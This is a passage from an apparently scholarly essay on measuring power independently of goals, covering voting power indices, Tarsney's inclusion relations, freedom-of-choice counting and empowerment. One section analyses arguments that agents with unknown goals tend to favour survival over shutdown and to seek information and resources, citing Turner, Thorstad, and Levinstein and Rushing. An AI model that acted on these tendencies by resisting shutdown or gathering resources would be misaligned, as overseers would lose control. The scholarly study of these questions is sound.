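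The other assumption is that the list of outcomes is the right one. The political scientists Garrett and Tsebelis (1999) challenged this for voting power in *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices*. They objected that if analysts represent uncertainty by spreading outcomes evenly over the possible states of the world, their conclusions depend heavily on how they divide up those states.

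Dividing an outcome more finely can also reverse the ranking of Ann and Bob. Suppose A comes in four versions and Ann can choose among them. A model that distinguishes the versions has seven outcomes instead of four, and Ann can bring about four of them. If each of the seven is equally likely to be the only one wanted, her average success rises from ¼ to 4/7, and Bob's drops from ¾ to 3/7. Ann is now ahead, though neither of them can do anything they couldn't do before. Counting outcomes gives the same reversal, so a measure that doesn't use goals has the same problem here as one that uses a prior.

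It seems right to reply that a model should distinguish two outcomes whenever the agent might care about the difference, but this brings goals back in, since someone has to judge which differences those are. If Ann's four versions of A differ only in the position of a speck of dust, most people would count them as one. They would be relying on an opinion about what agents usually want, which symmetry was supposed to make unnecessary.

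### The Banzhaf index and its critics

Political scientists have had much the same argument about voting. The Banzhaf index measures voting power without using anyone's preferences. A set of voters is *winning* if their votes together reach the quota, and a voter has a *swing* in a winning set if the set would lose without that voter. The absolute version divides a voter's number of swings by the number of ways the other voters could vote, which is 2^(n−1) for n voters. The normalised version divides it by the total number of swings for all voters, so the shares add up to 1.

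Suppose Frank has 50 shares in a company, Grace has 49 and Henry has 1, and a motion needs 51 to pass.

| Winning set | Shares | Who has a swing |
|---|---|---|
| Frank and Grace | 99 | both |
| Frank and Henry | 51 | both |
| all three | 100 | Frank only |

Frank has three swings, and Grace and Henry have one each. Their normalised power is therefore 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, and their absolute power is ¾, ¼ and ¼. Grace has 49 times as many shares as Henry but no more power, because either of them can help Frank pass a motion, but together they are one share short of passing one without him.

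Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, trace the measure to the statistician Lionel Penrose, who proposed essentially the same one in 1946, nineteen years before Banzhaf. They interpret the absolute value as the probability, before anything is known about the voters, that a given voter will decide the outcome. If Grace and Henry each toss a coin to decide how to vote, Frank's vote decides the outcome unless both vote against, so his absolute value is ¾.

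Critics have objected to the index because real voters don't toss coins. Garrett and Tsebelis (1996), in *An institutional critique of intergovernmentalism*, imagine seven governments with one vote each, any five of which can pass a measure. The index gives each government 1/7. But suppose the governments are lined up from those wanting the least European integration to those wanting the most. Governments 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 would never form a winning group without 5, because any change that suited both 4 and 6 would also suit 5. Of the 21 possible groups of five, only three have no gaps: 1 to 5, 2 to 6 and 3 to 7. The two governments at the ends each belong to one of these groups, their neighbours to two, and the three in the middle to all three. Dividing by the total of 15 memberships gives shares of 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 3/15, 3/15, 2/15 and 1/15.

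On this calculation, governments in the middle have three times as much power as those at the ends, despite having the same vote. Felsenthal and Machover object that the ban on gaps is one-sided, since it applies to governments voting for a measure but not to those voting against. If the point is influence over whether a measure passes, they see no reason to treat the two sides differently. Their objection affects the numbers more than the general point that the index counts some combinations of votes that hardly ever occur.

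Garrett and Tsebelis reject the reply that governments' positions in the European Union vary so much between issues that they might as well be random. In *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?* (1999), they add that indices cannot capture the procedures that determine who may propose legislation and when. This second objection does not depend on the voter's own goals. A government that can make proposals has options that other governments lack, and a decision tree can include those options.

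Felsenthal and Machover defend the preference-free index as a tool for designing constitutions. They argue that designers shouldn't fit a constitution to current preferences, because governments and their alliances change. Alignments also vary by issue, so Britain and Spain might be at opposite extremes on fishing but close together on something else. Felsenthal and Machover agree that a study of actual influence should take preferences into account, but they want to compare its result with the preference-free value as a benchmark.

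The economists Steunenberg, Schmidtchen and Koboldt had proposed a "strategic" index that measures how close the result of a vote is, on average, to what a voter wants, compared with the average for a "dummy" whose vote never matters. Felsenthal and Machover assume that the voters' preferred results, the proposal and the status quo are drawn independently at random from a perfectly symmetric set of possibilities. They prove that with this prior, the strategic index equals the absolute Banzhaf measure, which uses no goals, multiplied by a constant that is the same for all voters.

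In the simplest case there are two possible results and the constant is 1. Suppose a motion passes with probability ¾ if Frank votes for it and fails if he votes against it. If he is equally likely to want either result, he gets his way with probability 7/8. He therefore misses his preferred result with probability 1/8, compared with ½ for a dummy. The index is the proportion by which Frank's vote reduces the failure rate, (½ − 1/8) ÷ ½ = ¾, which equals his absolute Banzhaf value. With a symmetric prior over preferences, the preferences don't affect the answer, and a measure that refers to them gives the same value as one that doesn't.

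Preference-based measures still have defenders. In *On the Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, Schmidtchen and Steunenberg (2014) returned to the strategic index and presented it as a way to combine preferences, decision-making rules, and the players' strategic calculations.

### Is an unused ability still power?

Braham and Holler's objection to preference-based indices is conceptual, and doesn't depend on how much anyone knows. Their article (also a chapter of Braham 2004, *Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success*) discusses an example from Napel and Widgrén with the same winning sets as Frank's company. Suppose Frank can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer to either Grace or Henry of a tiny share of the proceeds in return for their vote, and can turn to the other if refused. A tiny share is better than nothing, so whoever he asks will accept. Napel and Widgrén concluded that Grace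 and Henry are practically powerless, whereas the absolute Banzhaf measure gives each ¼.

Braham and Holler reply that this confuses being unwilling with being unable. They imagine Robinson Crusoe with a laptop on which he can either read *Treasure Island* or watch a Wagner opera. He can't stand Wagner, so he always reads, but it would be absurd to infer that he is unable to watch the opera. Similarly, the US Congress has the power to override a presidential veto even if the president never vetoes anything. Grace will not turn Frank down, but she could, and then he would not have her vote.

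Felsenthal and Machover distinguish two kinds of power: influence over whether a motion passes, and the share of a prize that a voter can expect from being on the winning side. Frank's low offer shows that Grace would get very little of the prize, but it doesn't show that she has no influence on the vote. The two sides are therefore partly answering different questions.

Braham and Holler disagree with Napel and Widgrén about what counts as an option. Braham and Holler allow that a true phobia can remove an option, since someone with a phobia isn't free to choose it, but they deny that a dislike can. *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index* gives the example of a claustrophobic person and a keen dieter, both of whom always avoid the lift and take the stairs. Napel and Widgrén argue that there is no sharp line between strong dislike and phobia. They are probably right, but the clear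 cases can still be told apart by asking Goldman's question about what a person would get if they wanted something else. The dieter would take the lift if he stopped caring about exercise, while the claustrophobic person might badly want to take it and still fail.

Napel and Widgrén also argue that people anticipate one another, as Dan's colleagues might when they draft a motion. What a man can bring about on a first date may depend on what the woman thinks he wants. The US government's beliefs about what the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi would do with his purchases partly determined what he could buy with his oil revenues.

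This argument is compatible with much of what Braham and Holler hold. They exclude only the preferences of the person whose power they are measuring, and they set aside the role of other people's preferences. They also accept that preferences help predict what someone will do with power. Napel and Widgrén agree that power concerns possible outcomes and not the utility attached to them. Both sides could accept a method that uses other people's preferences and beliefs to draw the decision tree, and then assesses the option set without reference to the agent's goals. The method is harder to apply if other people know those goals and the forecaster doesn't, because the forecaster then needs a separate tree for each goal the agent might have. One tree is enough if other people know no more than the forecaster does, because they can't tailor their responses to the agent's real goals.

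### What a forecaster needs

The right measure of power depends on what the forecaster wants to predict. Predicting whether a motion will pass requires the voters' actual preferences, and Garrett and Tsebelis are right that an index without them is a poor guide. But a forecaster may also want to predict whether someone will try to gain voting power when nobody knows how that person would use it, which requires a measure that doesn't depend on the person's actual preferences.

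Suppose Henry can buy one more share, either from Grace or from Frank. If he buys from Grace, the holdings become 50, 48 and 2. The winning sets stay the same, so he gains no voting power. If he buys from Frank, the holdings become 49, 49 and 2, and any two of the three can now pass a motion. Henry's vote is then decisive whenever the others disagree, so his absolute Banzhaf value doubles from ¼ to ½. An observer who doesn't know Henry's opinions can predict that he will be more interested in Frank's share than in Grace's, provided he cares about the company's decisions. The observer couldn't predict this from the size of Henry's holding, because he has two shares after either purchase.

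How much Henry gains from Frank's share depends on whose side he is on. The following table gives the probability that a vote goes the way Henry wants if Frank and Grace vote independently and are each equally likely to vote either way.

| Henry's opinions | With 1 share | With a second share, from Frank | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| unrelated to those of the others | 5/8 | 3/4 | 1/8 |
| always the same as Frank's | 1 | 1 | 0 |
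| always the same as Grace's | 3/4 | 1 | 1/4 |

The Banzhaf calculation corresponds to the first row. An observer who knows that Henry always agrees with Frank can predict more accurately that he will pay nothing for the share. Another observer may know only that Henry always sides with one of the other two, and think each equally likely. Henry's average gain is then 1/8, as in the first row, but the forecast is different. If the share has a price that is worth less to Henry than a gain of 1/8, he will certainly buy it when his opinions are unrelated to the others', but this second observer can give only even odds that he will buy it.

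## Comparing ranges of outcomes by inclusion

An observer who knows nothing about an agent's goals can still assume that extra options never hurt an agent that can ignore them without loss. Tarsney starts from comparisons based on this fact and asks how far one can loosen them before they no longer predict what agents choose.

### Random agents

Tarsney models an agent with unknown goals by drawing its utility function from a distribution that meets the three conditions described earlier: it is *symmetric* between outcomes, *regular* (every region of utility functions with positive volume has positive probability) and *almost surely non-uniform* (indifference between all outcomes has probability zero). The argument for regularity is that someone who doesn't know the agent's goals can't rule out any kind of goal.

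A *random agent* is an expected utility maximiser whose utility function comes from such a distribution. It chooses at random between options it values equally. The agent is certain that its utilities won't change and that it will go on maximising.

Regularity is easy to satisfy. A prior that gives Carol's three outcomes the values 1, 0.4 and 0 in some unknown order is not regular, since it allows only six utility functions. But an observer could put 99% of the probability very close to those six, spread the other 1% over all other utility functions, and satisfy all three conditions.

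These conditions are weaker in some respects than the ones Gallow uses. He assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, and that each is as likely to be a given amount above the average as below it. It follows that a random agent facing two lotteries is equally likely to prefer either. Tarsney's conditions don't imply this. Consider a choice between outcome 1 for certain and an equal chance of outcomes 1, 2 and 3. If one of the three, chosen at random, is worth nearly 1 and the other two nearly 0, the agent takes the certain outcome with probability ⅓. If two are worth nearly 1 and the third nearly 0, it does so with probability ⅔. Both priors can be symmetric and regular, so Tarsney can prove less about this choice than Gallow can, but his results hold for agents of both kinds.

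### Three grades of convergence

A relation that ranks decision trees by power is useful to a forecaster only if agents tend to choose the trees it ranks higher. Tarsney distinguishes three grades of this. Suppose a random agent has two possible actions, one leading to tree t and the other to tree s, and the relation ranks t above s. The relation is

- *weakly* convergent if the agent is always at least as likely to choose t as s,
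- *strictly* convergent if it is always more likely to choose t, and
- *absolutely* convergent if it always chooses t with probability 1.

"Always" means for every distribution that meets the three conditions. A relation can be strictly convergent even if agents choose the higher-ranked tree only 50.1% of the time.

Tarsney proposes four relations. In the table, X ⊂ Y means that Y contains all of X and something else, and π is any way of swapping the labels of outcomes.

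| Relation | t offers more power than s if | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | L(s) ⊂ L(t) | strict |
| Interiority | L(s) ⊂ the interior of L(t) | absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | π(L(s)) ⊂ L(t) for some π | weak |
| Permuted interiority | π(L(s)) ⊂ the interior of L(t) for some π | strict |

### Inclusion

Carol's old employer has promised to take her back if a new employer makes her an offer. Her option set is then the triangle with corners (0, 1, 0), (½, 0, ½) and (0, ½, ½), where the numbers are the probabilities of the new job, the old job and no job. Without the promise, she loses the last corner and has only the line between the other two. That line is one side of the triangle, so by inclusion the promise gives her more power.

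If the promise is free, a random agent in her place chooses it with probability 7/12, or about 58%. The agent gains from the promise only if (0, ½, ½) is its best option. For that, it must prefer no job to the old job, or it would simply stay, and it must prefer the old job to the new one, or it would take the new one when it could. This is one of six possible rankings of the outcomes, and leaving ties aside, each has probability 1/6 by symmetry. In the other five cases, the agent is indifferent to the promise and accepts it half the time, so the total is 1/6 + ½ × 5/6 = 7/12.

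Tarsney's general proof that inclusion is strictly convergent has the same structure. If L(t) contains all of L(s), then an agent's best lottery in L(s) is also available in t, so no agent does worse with t. The proof must then show that there is some chance of an agent that does strictly better with t.

If a lottery l is in L(t) but not in L(s), a straight line across the triangle of lotteries can separate l from all of L(s), because L(s) is convex and contains its edges. With four outcomes, the lotteries fill a pyramid, and a plane separates them instead. Such a boundary is called a *hyperplane* in general, and a standard theorem guarantees that a separating hyperplane exists for any number of outcomes.

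The line matters because expected utility is a weighted sum of probabilities, so for any non-uniform utility function, the lotteries with a given expected utility lie on a straight line, with better lotteries on one side and worse ones on the other. Conversely, any straight line across the triangle is such a line for some utility function. So l has higher expected utility than everything in L(s) for some utility function. In Carol's case, one such function assigns 1 to no job, 0.4 to the old job and 0 to the new job. The lottery (0, ½, ½) is then worth 0.7, and the best she can do without the promise is 0.5. The line of lotteries worth 0.6 separates (0, ½, ½) from the lotteries available to her without the promise.

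A single utility function might have probability zero, so the proof needs a region of them with positive probability. Here the expected utility of l exceeds that of the best alternative by 0.2. If the value of each outcome changes by less than 0.1, the expected utility of l falls by less than 0.1 and that of the best alternative rises by less than 0.1, so l is still preferred. The utility functions within that distance form a region with positive volume, which has positive probability by regularity. A random agent therefore sometimes prefers t and never prefers s. Since it splits ties evenly, it chooses t more than half the time.

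Inclusion also implies that some agents would accept a risk to gain the extra power, but not that any particular agent would. An agent that values no job at 1, the old job at 0.4 and the new job at 0 would accept a risk p of being stuck with the new job in order to get the promise, as long as (1 − p) × 0.7 is more than 0.5. This holds when p is below 2/7, or about 29%. Carol would accept no risk, because with her actual values the promise has no value to her.

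### Inclusion as unanimity

L(t) contains L(s) exactly when agents would be at least as well off with t as with s, whatever their goals. If L(t) contains L(s), every utility function does at least as well with t. If L(t) lacks a lottery that s offers, a line separates that lottery from L(t), so some utility function does better with s.

Comparing by inclusion therefore makes goal-independent power consistent with goal-relative power. By inclusion, t offers at least as much power as s when t gives everyone at least as much goal-relative power, whatever their goals. Inclusion doesn't rank Ann's and Bob's positions because someone who most wants A would rank them differently from someone who most wants B.

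The equivalence depends on the agent being able to randomise. Everyone does at least as well choosing freely between A and B as having someone else toss a coin between them. But if the agent could not toss a coin itself, the fifty-fifty lottery would not be among its options, so there would be unanimity without inclusion.

Economists have used a similar test to compare how much freedom people have. *Notes on Effective Freedom* (Foster, 2010) starts from a collection of preference orderings a person might have. One set of alternatives offers more effective freedom than another if, for each of these orderings, it contains something that dominates everything in the other set. If the collection contains only one ordering, alternatives the person wouldn't choose don't affect the comparison, as on a goal-relative measure. If it contains every possible ordering, the set offering more freedom must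 include every alternative in the other set, since any missing alternative might be the person's favourite.

Foster's test can rank more pairs of situations as an observer rules out more goals. For example, an observer who is sure that A is not Fay's favourite can drop all the orderings that put A first. The remaining orderings all rank Bob's position above Ann's, although neither option set contains the other.

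### Interiority

Under inclusion, most agents may not benefit from the extra options. Interiority is a stronger relation that rules this out. A lottery is in the interior of L(t) if the agent could shift a little probability from any outcome to any other and stay within L(t). So t outranks s by interiority if L(t) extends beyond L(s) in every direction.

For example, someone in Carol's line of work may face equal chances of the new job, the old job and no job, with no influence over which she gets. A well-connected friend offers to raise the probability of whichever outcome she names from ⅓ to 0.4, lowering the other two equally. Her option set grows from the point at the centre of the triangle to a small triangle around it. Her best expected utility was the average of her three values, and is now 0.9 times that average plus 0.1 times her highest value. This is an improvement unless her three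 values are all the same. With Carol's values of 1, 0.4 and 0, it rises from 0.467 to 0.52.

In the general case, the agent's best lottery in L(s) is in the interior of L(t). If the agent does not value all outcomes equally, it can therefore move a little probability from an outcome it values less to one it values more and still have a lottery available in t. This new lottery is better than anything in s. A random agent has probability zero of valuing all outcomes equally, so it chooses t with probability 1.

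This strong result covers few situations. A lottery in the interior must give every outcome some probability, because the agent must be able to shift probability away from each one. If an agent can already guarantee something, even only that one outcome won't happen, then no other situation outranks the agent's current one by interiority. Carol can keep her old job for certain, so even a free choice among all three outcomes wouldn't outrank her present position. This is correct, because someone whose favourite outcome is the old job would gain nothing from such a choice.

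### Relabelling the outcomes

Neither relation can rank Ann's position against Bob's, because A is missing from Bob's. Tarsney therefore loosens both by letting the observer relabel the outcomes before comparing. Under *permuted inclusion*, t offers at least as much power as s if L(t) contains a relabelled copy of L(s). Swapping A and B turns Ann's certainty of A into a certainty of B, which Bob can bring about, so Bob's position now ranks higher. The prediction is also right in this case because, leaving ties aside, a random agent prefers Ann's position only if A is its favourite of the four outcomes, which has probability ¼.

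In general, permuted inclusion is at least weakly convergent. By symmetry, a random agent is as likely to prefer an option set to its relabelled copy as the reverse, and adding lotteries to the copy can't make it less attractive. But the additions don't always make the agent more likely to choose it, as Tarsney shows with a three-outcome example. Going up leads to the lottery (½, ⅓, ⅙). Going down leads to a choice between (⅓, ½, ⅙) and (⅙, ⅔, ⅙). Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the upper lottery into the first of the lower two, so going down offers strictly more power by permuted inclusion.

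| The agent wants only | Best chance if it goes up | Best chance if it goes down | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| outcome 1 | ½ | ⅓ | up |
| outcome 2 | ⅓ | ⅔ | down |
| outcome 3 | ⅙ | ⅙ | either |

The same pattern holds for all other utility functions. Outcome 3 has a probability of ⅙ whatever the agent does, so the choice depends only on whether it prefers outcome 1 or outcome 2. Each preference is equally likely, so a random agent goes down exactly half the time. The additional lottery, (⅙, ⅔, ⅙), raises some agents' chance of success from ½ to ⅔, but those agents would have gone down even without it.

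*Permuted interiority* requires the relabelled copy to be in the interior of L(t), which is enough to restore strict convergence. Suppose going up leads to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and going down leads to (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) but lets the agent shift up to 0.05 of probability from any outcome to any other. Without this adjustment, agents that prefer outcome 1 to outcome 3 would go up, and those with the opposite preference would go down. With it, agents that prefer outcome 1 to outcome 3 also go down if the difference is less than a tenth of the gap in utility between their best and worst outcomes. If the three utilities are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, these additional agents make up 1/30 of the total, so the chance of going down is 8/15, or about 53%.

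Tarsney's proof generalises this. An agent that is indifferent between L(s) and its relabelled copy strictly prefers t, because it can improve slightly on the copy. Agents with very similar goals also prefer t, and some of them slightly prefer L(s) to the copy. Regularity gives these agents positive probability, which breaks the tie. The convergence is not absolute, since an agent that cares only about outcome 1 still goes up. (Tarsney illustrates this last point with a free choice between two of four outcomes. Strictly speaking, that example fails, because the option set is a line, which has no interior within the pyramid of lotteries.)

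### How finely to divide outcomes

Turner and colleagues used a forerunner of permuted inclusion. They asked whether the set of paths open to an agent from one state "contains a copy" of the set open from another. As Thorstad explains, their model includes a shutdown state that the agent can never leave and two rooms it can move around in. The set of paths open from either room contains a relabelled copy of the set open from the shutdown state, so most reward functions favour entering a room.

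Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can wander through but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of each room, and the same reasoning implies that most reward functions favour going there. If its states are harmless internal processes such as counting sheep, designers could keep agents out of trouble just by telling them about Dreamland. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar its states are and value them all about the same. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but points out that accepting it means giving up the kind of counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

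Relabelling makes permuted inclusion sensitive to how finely outcomes are divided. Dividing A into four versions, all open to Ann, put her ahead of Bob. Plain inclusion is safer because a finer division can destroy a ranking by strict inclusion but never reverse it. If t strictly includes s on the coarser description, s cannot include t on the finer one, because s would then also have everything t has on the coarser one.

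There is still a serious possibility that inclusion cannot rank an agent's choices. Gallow distinguishes "small world" decisions, in which different choices can lead to the same outcome, from "grand world" decisions, in which every outcome records which choice the agent made. In a grand world decision, the option sets after two different choices never overlap, so neither can contain the other. Gallow thinks real decisions are grand world decisions, because an agent may care about what it has to do to get a result.

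Suppose Carol could resign without risk and then choose between the new job and the old one. If she cares only about which job she ends up with, the outcomes available if she resigns include the one available if she stays. She strictly prefers resigning if she likes the new job better and is indifferent otherwise, so a random agent in her place resigns with probability ¾. But she might find it humiliating to ask for her old job back. Keeping it and returning to it are then different outcomes, and inclusion no longer ranks the two choices. Permuted inclusion still ranks resigning higher. A random agent stays only if keeping the old job is the best of the three outcomes, so it resigns with probability ⅔.

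### Survival, information and resources

Tarsney argues that inclusion and interiority cover several of the instrumental goals that Omohundro and Bostrom listed. Survival is the clearest example. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left. If the agent could get the same lottery by staying alive and doing nothing, then the range of lotteries it has by surviving includes the one it has after destruction. Survival will usually outrank destruction by interiority as well, unless the lottery after destruction is on the boundary of what the agent could bring about alive.

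The comparison assumes, as an idealisation, that being alive and idle is no different from being dead. But an idle agent still uses resources, and other people may treat it differently from a dead one. The two also differ for an agent that values its own survival for its own sake. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to kill itself. A model that allows for this goal has to treat being idle and being dead as different outcomes, so the range of outcomes available if the agent survives no longer includes the outcome of its destruction. Levinstein and Rushing expect survival to matter to most AI systems with goals, but add that the survival of a successor with the same goals might be just as useful. They also note that a system may need neither once it has achieved everything it wants.

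*Information* expands an option set because an agent can use it or ignore it. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes and an agent may open one. Without a clue, its probability of getting the prize is 0.5 whichever box it opens. With a free clue that is right 80% of the time, that probability is 0.8 if it follows the clue, 0.5 if it ignores the clue, and 0.2 if it does the opposite. By randomising, it can bring about any probability between 0.2 and 0.8, which includes the original 0.5. Tarsney treats cognitive improvement the same way when it lets an agent get more out of the evidence it already has.

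This is closely related to statistician I. J. Good's theorem that free information never has negative value for an expected utility maximiser. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) dates Good's proof to 1967 and points to two earlier versions of the idea, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson.

The theorem has exceptions when its assumptions fail. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls its conclusion "clearly false". According to *Don't Look Now*, by Ahmed and Salow, the right advice is to make one's act depend on the answer to a question, and looking first is rational only when it is a way to do that. This fits the boxes example, where the clue expands the agent's options by letting its choice of box depend on where the prize is. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem doesn't extend to agents with imprecise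 beliefs or desires, given plausible theories of how such agents choose.

Gallow describes an agent who would give up paperclips to avoid information. She wants only paperclips, and she always picks the act she would be gladdest to learn she had chosen. Yesterday, a predictor that is never wrong gave her 100 paperclips if it foresaw that she would hand over one tomorrow, and nothing otherwise. Today, she can give up 90 paperclips to avoid hearing the prediction. If she hears it, she will keep the one paperclip tomorrow, because by then she could only lose by handing it over. The predictor will have foreseen this, so she ends up with nothing. If she doesn't hear it, she will hand the paperclip over, because doing so is a sign that she received the 100. She then ends up with 100 − 90 − 1 = 9, so if she takes her own later choices as given, she will give up the 90 to avoid the prediction. This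 can't happen in Tarsney's decision trees, where the probabilities of chance events are fixed in advance and don't depend on the agent's strategy.

Resources such as money, energy or computing power would increase an agent's power by interiority if they made it better at bringing about every outcome. Tarsney admits that this involves considerable idealisation. Levinstein and Rushing think survival serves more goals than money does. A great mathematician would cross the street for an extra $10 million, but might not want to spend much of her life getting rich. Political office serves fewer goals still. Most people would take an easy $10 million, but many would actively avoid becoming president of the United States, which helps with a lot of goals but gets in the way of others, such as playing professional baseball or avoiding the media.

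Inclusion requires less than interiority, since the agent only has to be able to give the money away and return to its original position. In all three cases, the extra power depends on the agent being able to decline what it has gained, by doing nothing, ignoring the clue or giving away the money. Sometimes this isn't possible. A lottery winner who gives everything away may still have to deal with relatives who heard about the win, and a president who resigns doesn't get her privacy back.

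### Choices that close something off

Tarsney accepts that inclusion and interiority are very demanding. Most, perhaps all, real choices close off something that another choice would leave open. Carol's original decision is an example. Staying gives her the old job for certain. Resigning gives her the lotteries on the line between (½, 0, ½) and (0, ½, ½), none of which makes any outcome certain. Neither set fits inside the other under any relabeling of the outcomes, so none of the four relations ranks them.

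An observer can still predict that Carol is more likely to resign than not. The chance that she resigns was two thirds when the values were 1, 0.4 and 0 in an unknown order, and one half when 0.6 replaced 0.4. A regular prior allows for middle values on both sides of the halfway point, so the chance lies strictly between these two figures for every prior that meets Tarsney's conditions. This confirms his remark that relations weaker than permuted interiority can also be strictly convergent, though no relation that ranks every pair of trees can be.

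His main reply is that idealised results can be informative. Good's theorem is useful even though information is almost never free, and economists learn from models of infinitely repeated games even though no game lasts forever. Similarly, inclusion and interiority may approximately hold in many real choices.

How well this works depends on which relation is only approximately true. When the employer's promise was free, a random agent chose it with probability 7/12, mostly because indifferent agents accepted it half the time. Suppose the promise now carries a 1% risk of ending up with no job, whatever the agent does afterwards. This risk gives the indifferent agents a reason to choose, and most of them decline. Only agents for which no job is the best outcome accept, so the probability falls to ⅓, and it would fall just as far if the risk were one in a million. The probability of choosing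 one tree over another can therefore jump when many agents are indifferent, although Tarsney states that it varies continuously with the trees' option sets.

Interiority is more robust, because every agent gains something from the extra power and can weigh that gain against the cost. If the friend's offer to raise one outcome's probability to 0.4 carried the same 1% risk, the gain would be at least 0.033 of the gap between the agent's best and worst outcomes, and the loss would be at most 0.01 of it, so any agent that cares at all about the result would still accept.

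## Counting options and measuring influence

Inclusion leaves most pairs of positions unranked. Giving each position a number would rank them all, and the simplest number is a count of the options an agent can choose. Economists have studied this idea as a measure of how much freedom of choice a menu offers, regardless of what the person wants from it.

### Why three axioms lead to counting

The economists Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms for ranking finite menus from which a person picks one option:

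- *No choice*: all menus with a single option offer the same freedom.
- *Strict monotonicity*: a menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- *Independence*: adding the same new option to two menus, or removing a shared option from both, doesn't change how they compare.

They proved that only the ranking that counts options satisfies all three. The proof starts with single-option menus. {A} and {C} tie because neither offers a choice. Adding B to both shows that {A, B} ties with {B, C}. Similarly, {B} and {D} tie, and adding C to both shows that {B, C} ties with {C, D}. So {A, B} ties with {C, D}, and similar steps show that any two menus of the same size tie.

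By strict monotonicity, {A, B} ranks above {A}. Adding C to both preserves the ranking, so {A, B, C} ranks above {A, C}. In general, a menu always ranks above the same menu with one option removed. If two menus differ in size, the larger one therefore ranks above any subset of itself that has as many options as the smaller one. That subset ties with the smaller menu, so the larger menu ranks above the smaller one.

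Pattanaik and Xu called this way of judging freedom "naive". Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, weakened the axioms one at a time to find out which was responsible for the counting result. If the axioms require only that adding a second option not reduce freedom, the only other possible ranking is one on which all menus tie. If independence also applies only to adding options and not to removing them, further rankings become possible, based on the number of options up to a limit, such as five, with all larger menus treated as equal. These are still forms of counting, so Foster concluded that the first axiom is mainly responsible for the result.

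That axiom resembles Tarsney's symmetry condition, since it treats single options as interchangeable. Foster thinks the complaint that counting leaves out other aspects of freedom has little force if no information about them is available. An observer who knows nothing about an agent's goals is in that position. Counting also helps this observer forecast choices well when each option's outcome is certain. Suppose a random agent must choose between a menu of m outcomes and a menu of n different ones. Each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, so, ignoring ties, it picks the first menu with probability m/(m + n).

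### Three terrible options

The economist Amartya Sen objected that three terrible options don't offer as much freedom as three good ones. If freedom were measured by counting options, a prisoner who may choose between three methods of execution would be as free as a graduate with three job offers, and a fourth method would make the prisoner freer than the graduate. Sen held that the extent of someone's freedom depends on the value of their options, and *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* traces a large literature to this view. Its rankings use a person's preferences to determine how valuable each option is.

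According to the interview *Grounding Equal Freedom*, Ian Carter's *A Measure of Freedom* (1999) was the first book-length treatment of the problem. Carter separates the amount of freedom from its value. Michael Garnett explains Carter's distinction between two kinds of value. The *specific* value of a liberty is the value of being free to do a particular thing, such as practising a religion, while its *non-specific* value is the value it has simply as liberty. Someone who accepts the distinction can say that the prisoner and the graduate have equally many options, but that the prisoner's are worth much less.

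Carter argues in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Freedom* that comparing different people's freedom becomes very hard if the overall amount of freedom a person has depends on values. For example, two people facing the same three doors would have different amounts of freedom if one liked what was behind the doors and the other didn't. The problem of the contented slave would also return, because a slave could become freer by learning to like his options.

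Ordinary judgements fit Carter's distinction fairly well. Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025), in *Freedom counts*, asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare menus of hospitals for two otherwise identical patients. For each of 15 pairs, participants said which menu offered more freedom, which contained the best hospital, and which was better overall. A large majority judged freedom as if they were counting options. Participants varied more in judging which menu was better overall, and most followed rules that depended on the quality of the hospitals. They also gave freedom some value in itself, preferring the menu with more freedom in 48% of the cases where its best hospital was no better than the other menu's. The survey gave people short lists of hospitals, so they never had to decide what counts as one option.

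Even the value freedom has in itself may not grow with every added option. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* lists five plausible conditions on this value and argues that they conflict. One is that adding an option doesn't increase the value if any rational person must like it less than the options already available, as might be true of a fourth method of execution.

A forecaster who knows which options are terrible can do more than count options, and can predict that Fay would choose the graduate's position over the prisoner's.

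### From counting to empowerment

Counting options assumes that people get exactly the option they pick. When chance is involved, any option set with more than one lottery contains infinitely many, so counting lotteries is useless. Counting only the outcomes an agent can make certain gives the wrong answer for Carol. That count is 1 if she stays in her old job and 0 if she resigns, but a random agent in her place is more likely to resign.

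*Empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, is designed for such cases. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, motivate it with the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather have than not, even with no bottle to open, because it is good to be prepared. They suggest that organisms without a specific goal may behave as if trying to keep many options open, since this usually helps them survive. A measure of preparedness should then apply in the same way to money in a bank account, social status among chimpanzees and the sugar around a bacterium.

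The definition uses *entropy*, which measures uncertainty. If S is what the agent's sensors will register later, and each possible reading s has probability p(s), then the entropy of S is

H(S) = −Σ p(s) × log₂ p(s).

This is 0 bits if the reading is certain, 1 bit for a fair coin and 2 bits for four equally likely readings. Let H(S|A) be the average uncertainty that remains once one knows the agent's action A. The *mutual information* between action and reading is the amount by which knowing the action reduces the uncertainty:

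I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S|A).

Suppose a lever sends a train left or right, but does the opposite of what the operator intends one time in ten. If the operator is equally likely to choose either direction, H(S) is 1 bit. Knowing the operator's choice leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about which way the train goes, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

Mutual information depends on how often the agent takes each action. Empowerment removes this dependence by using the action probabilities p(a) that make it as large as possible:

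empowerment = the maximum, over all p(a), of I(A; S).

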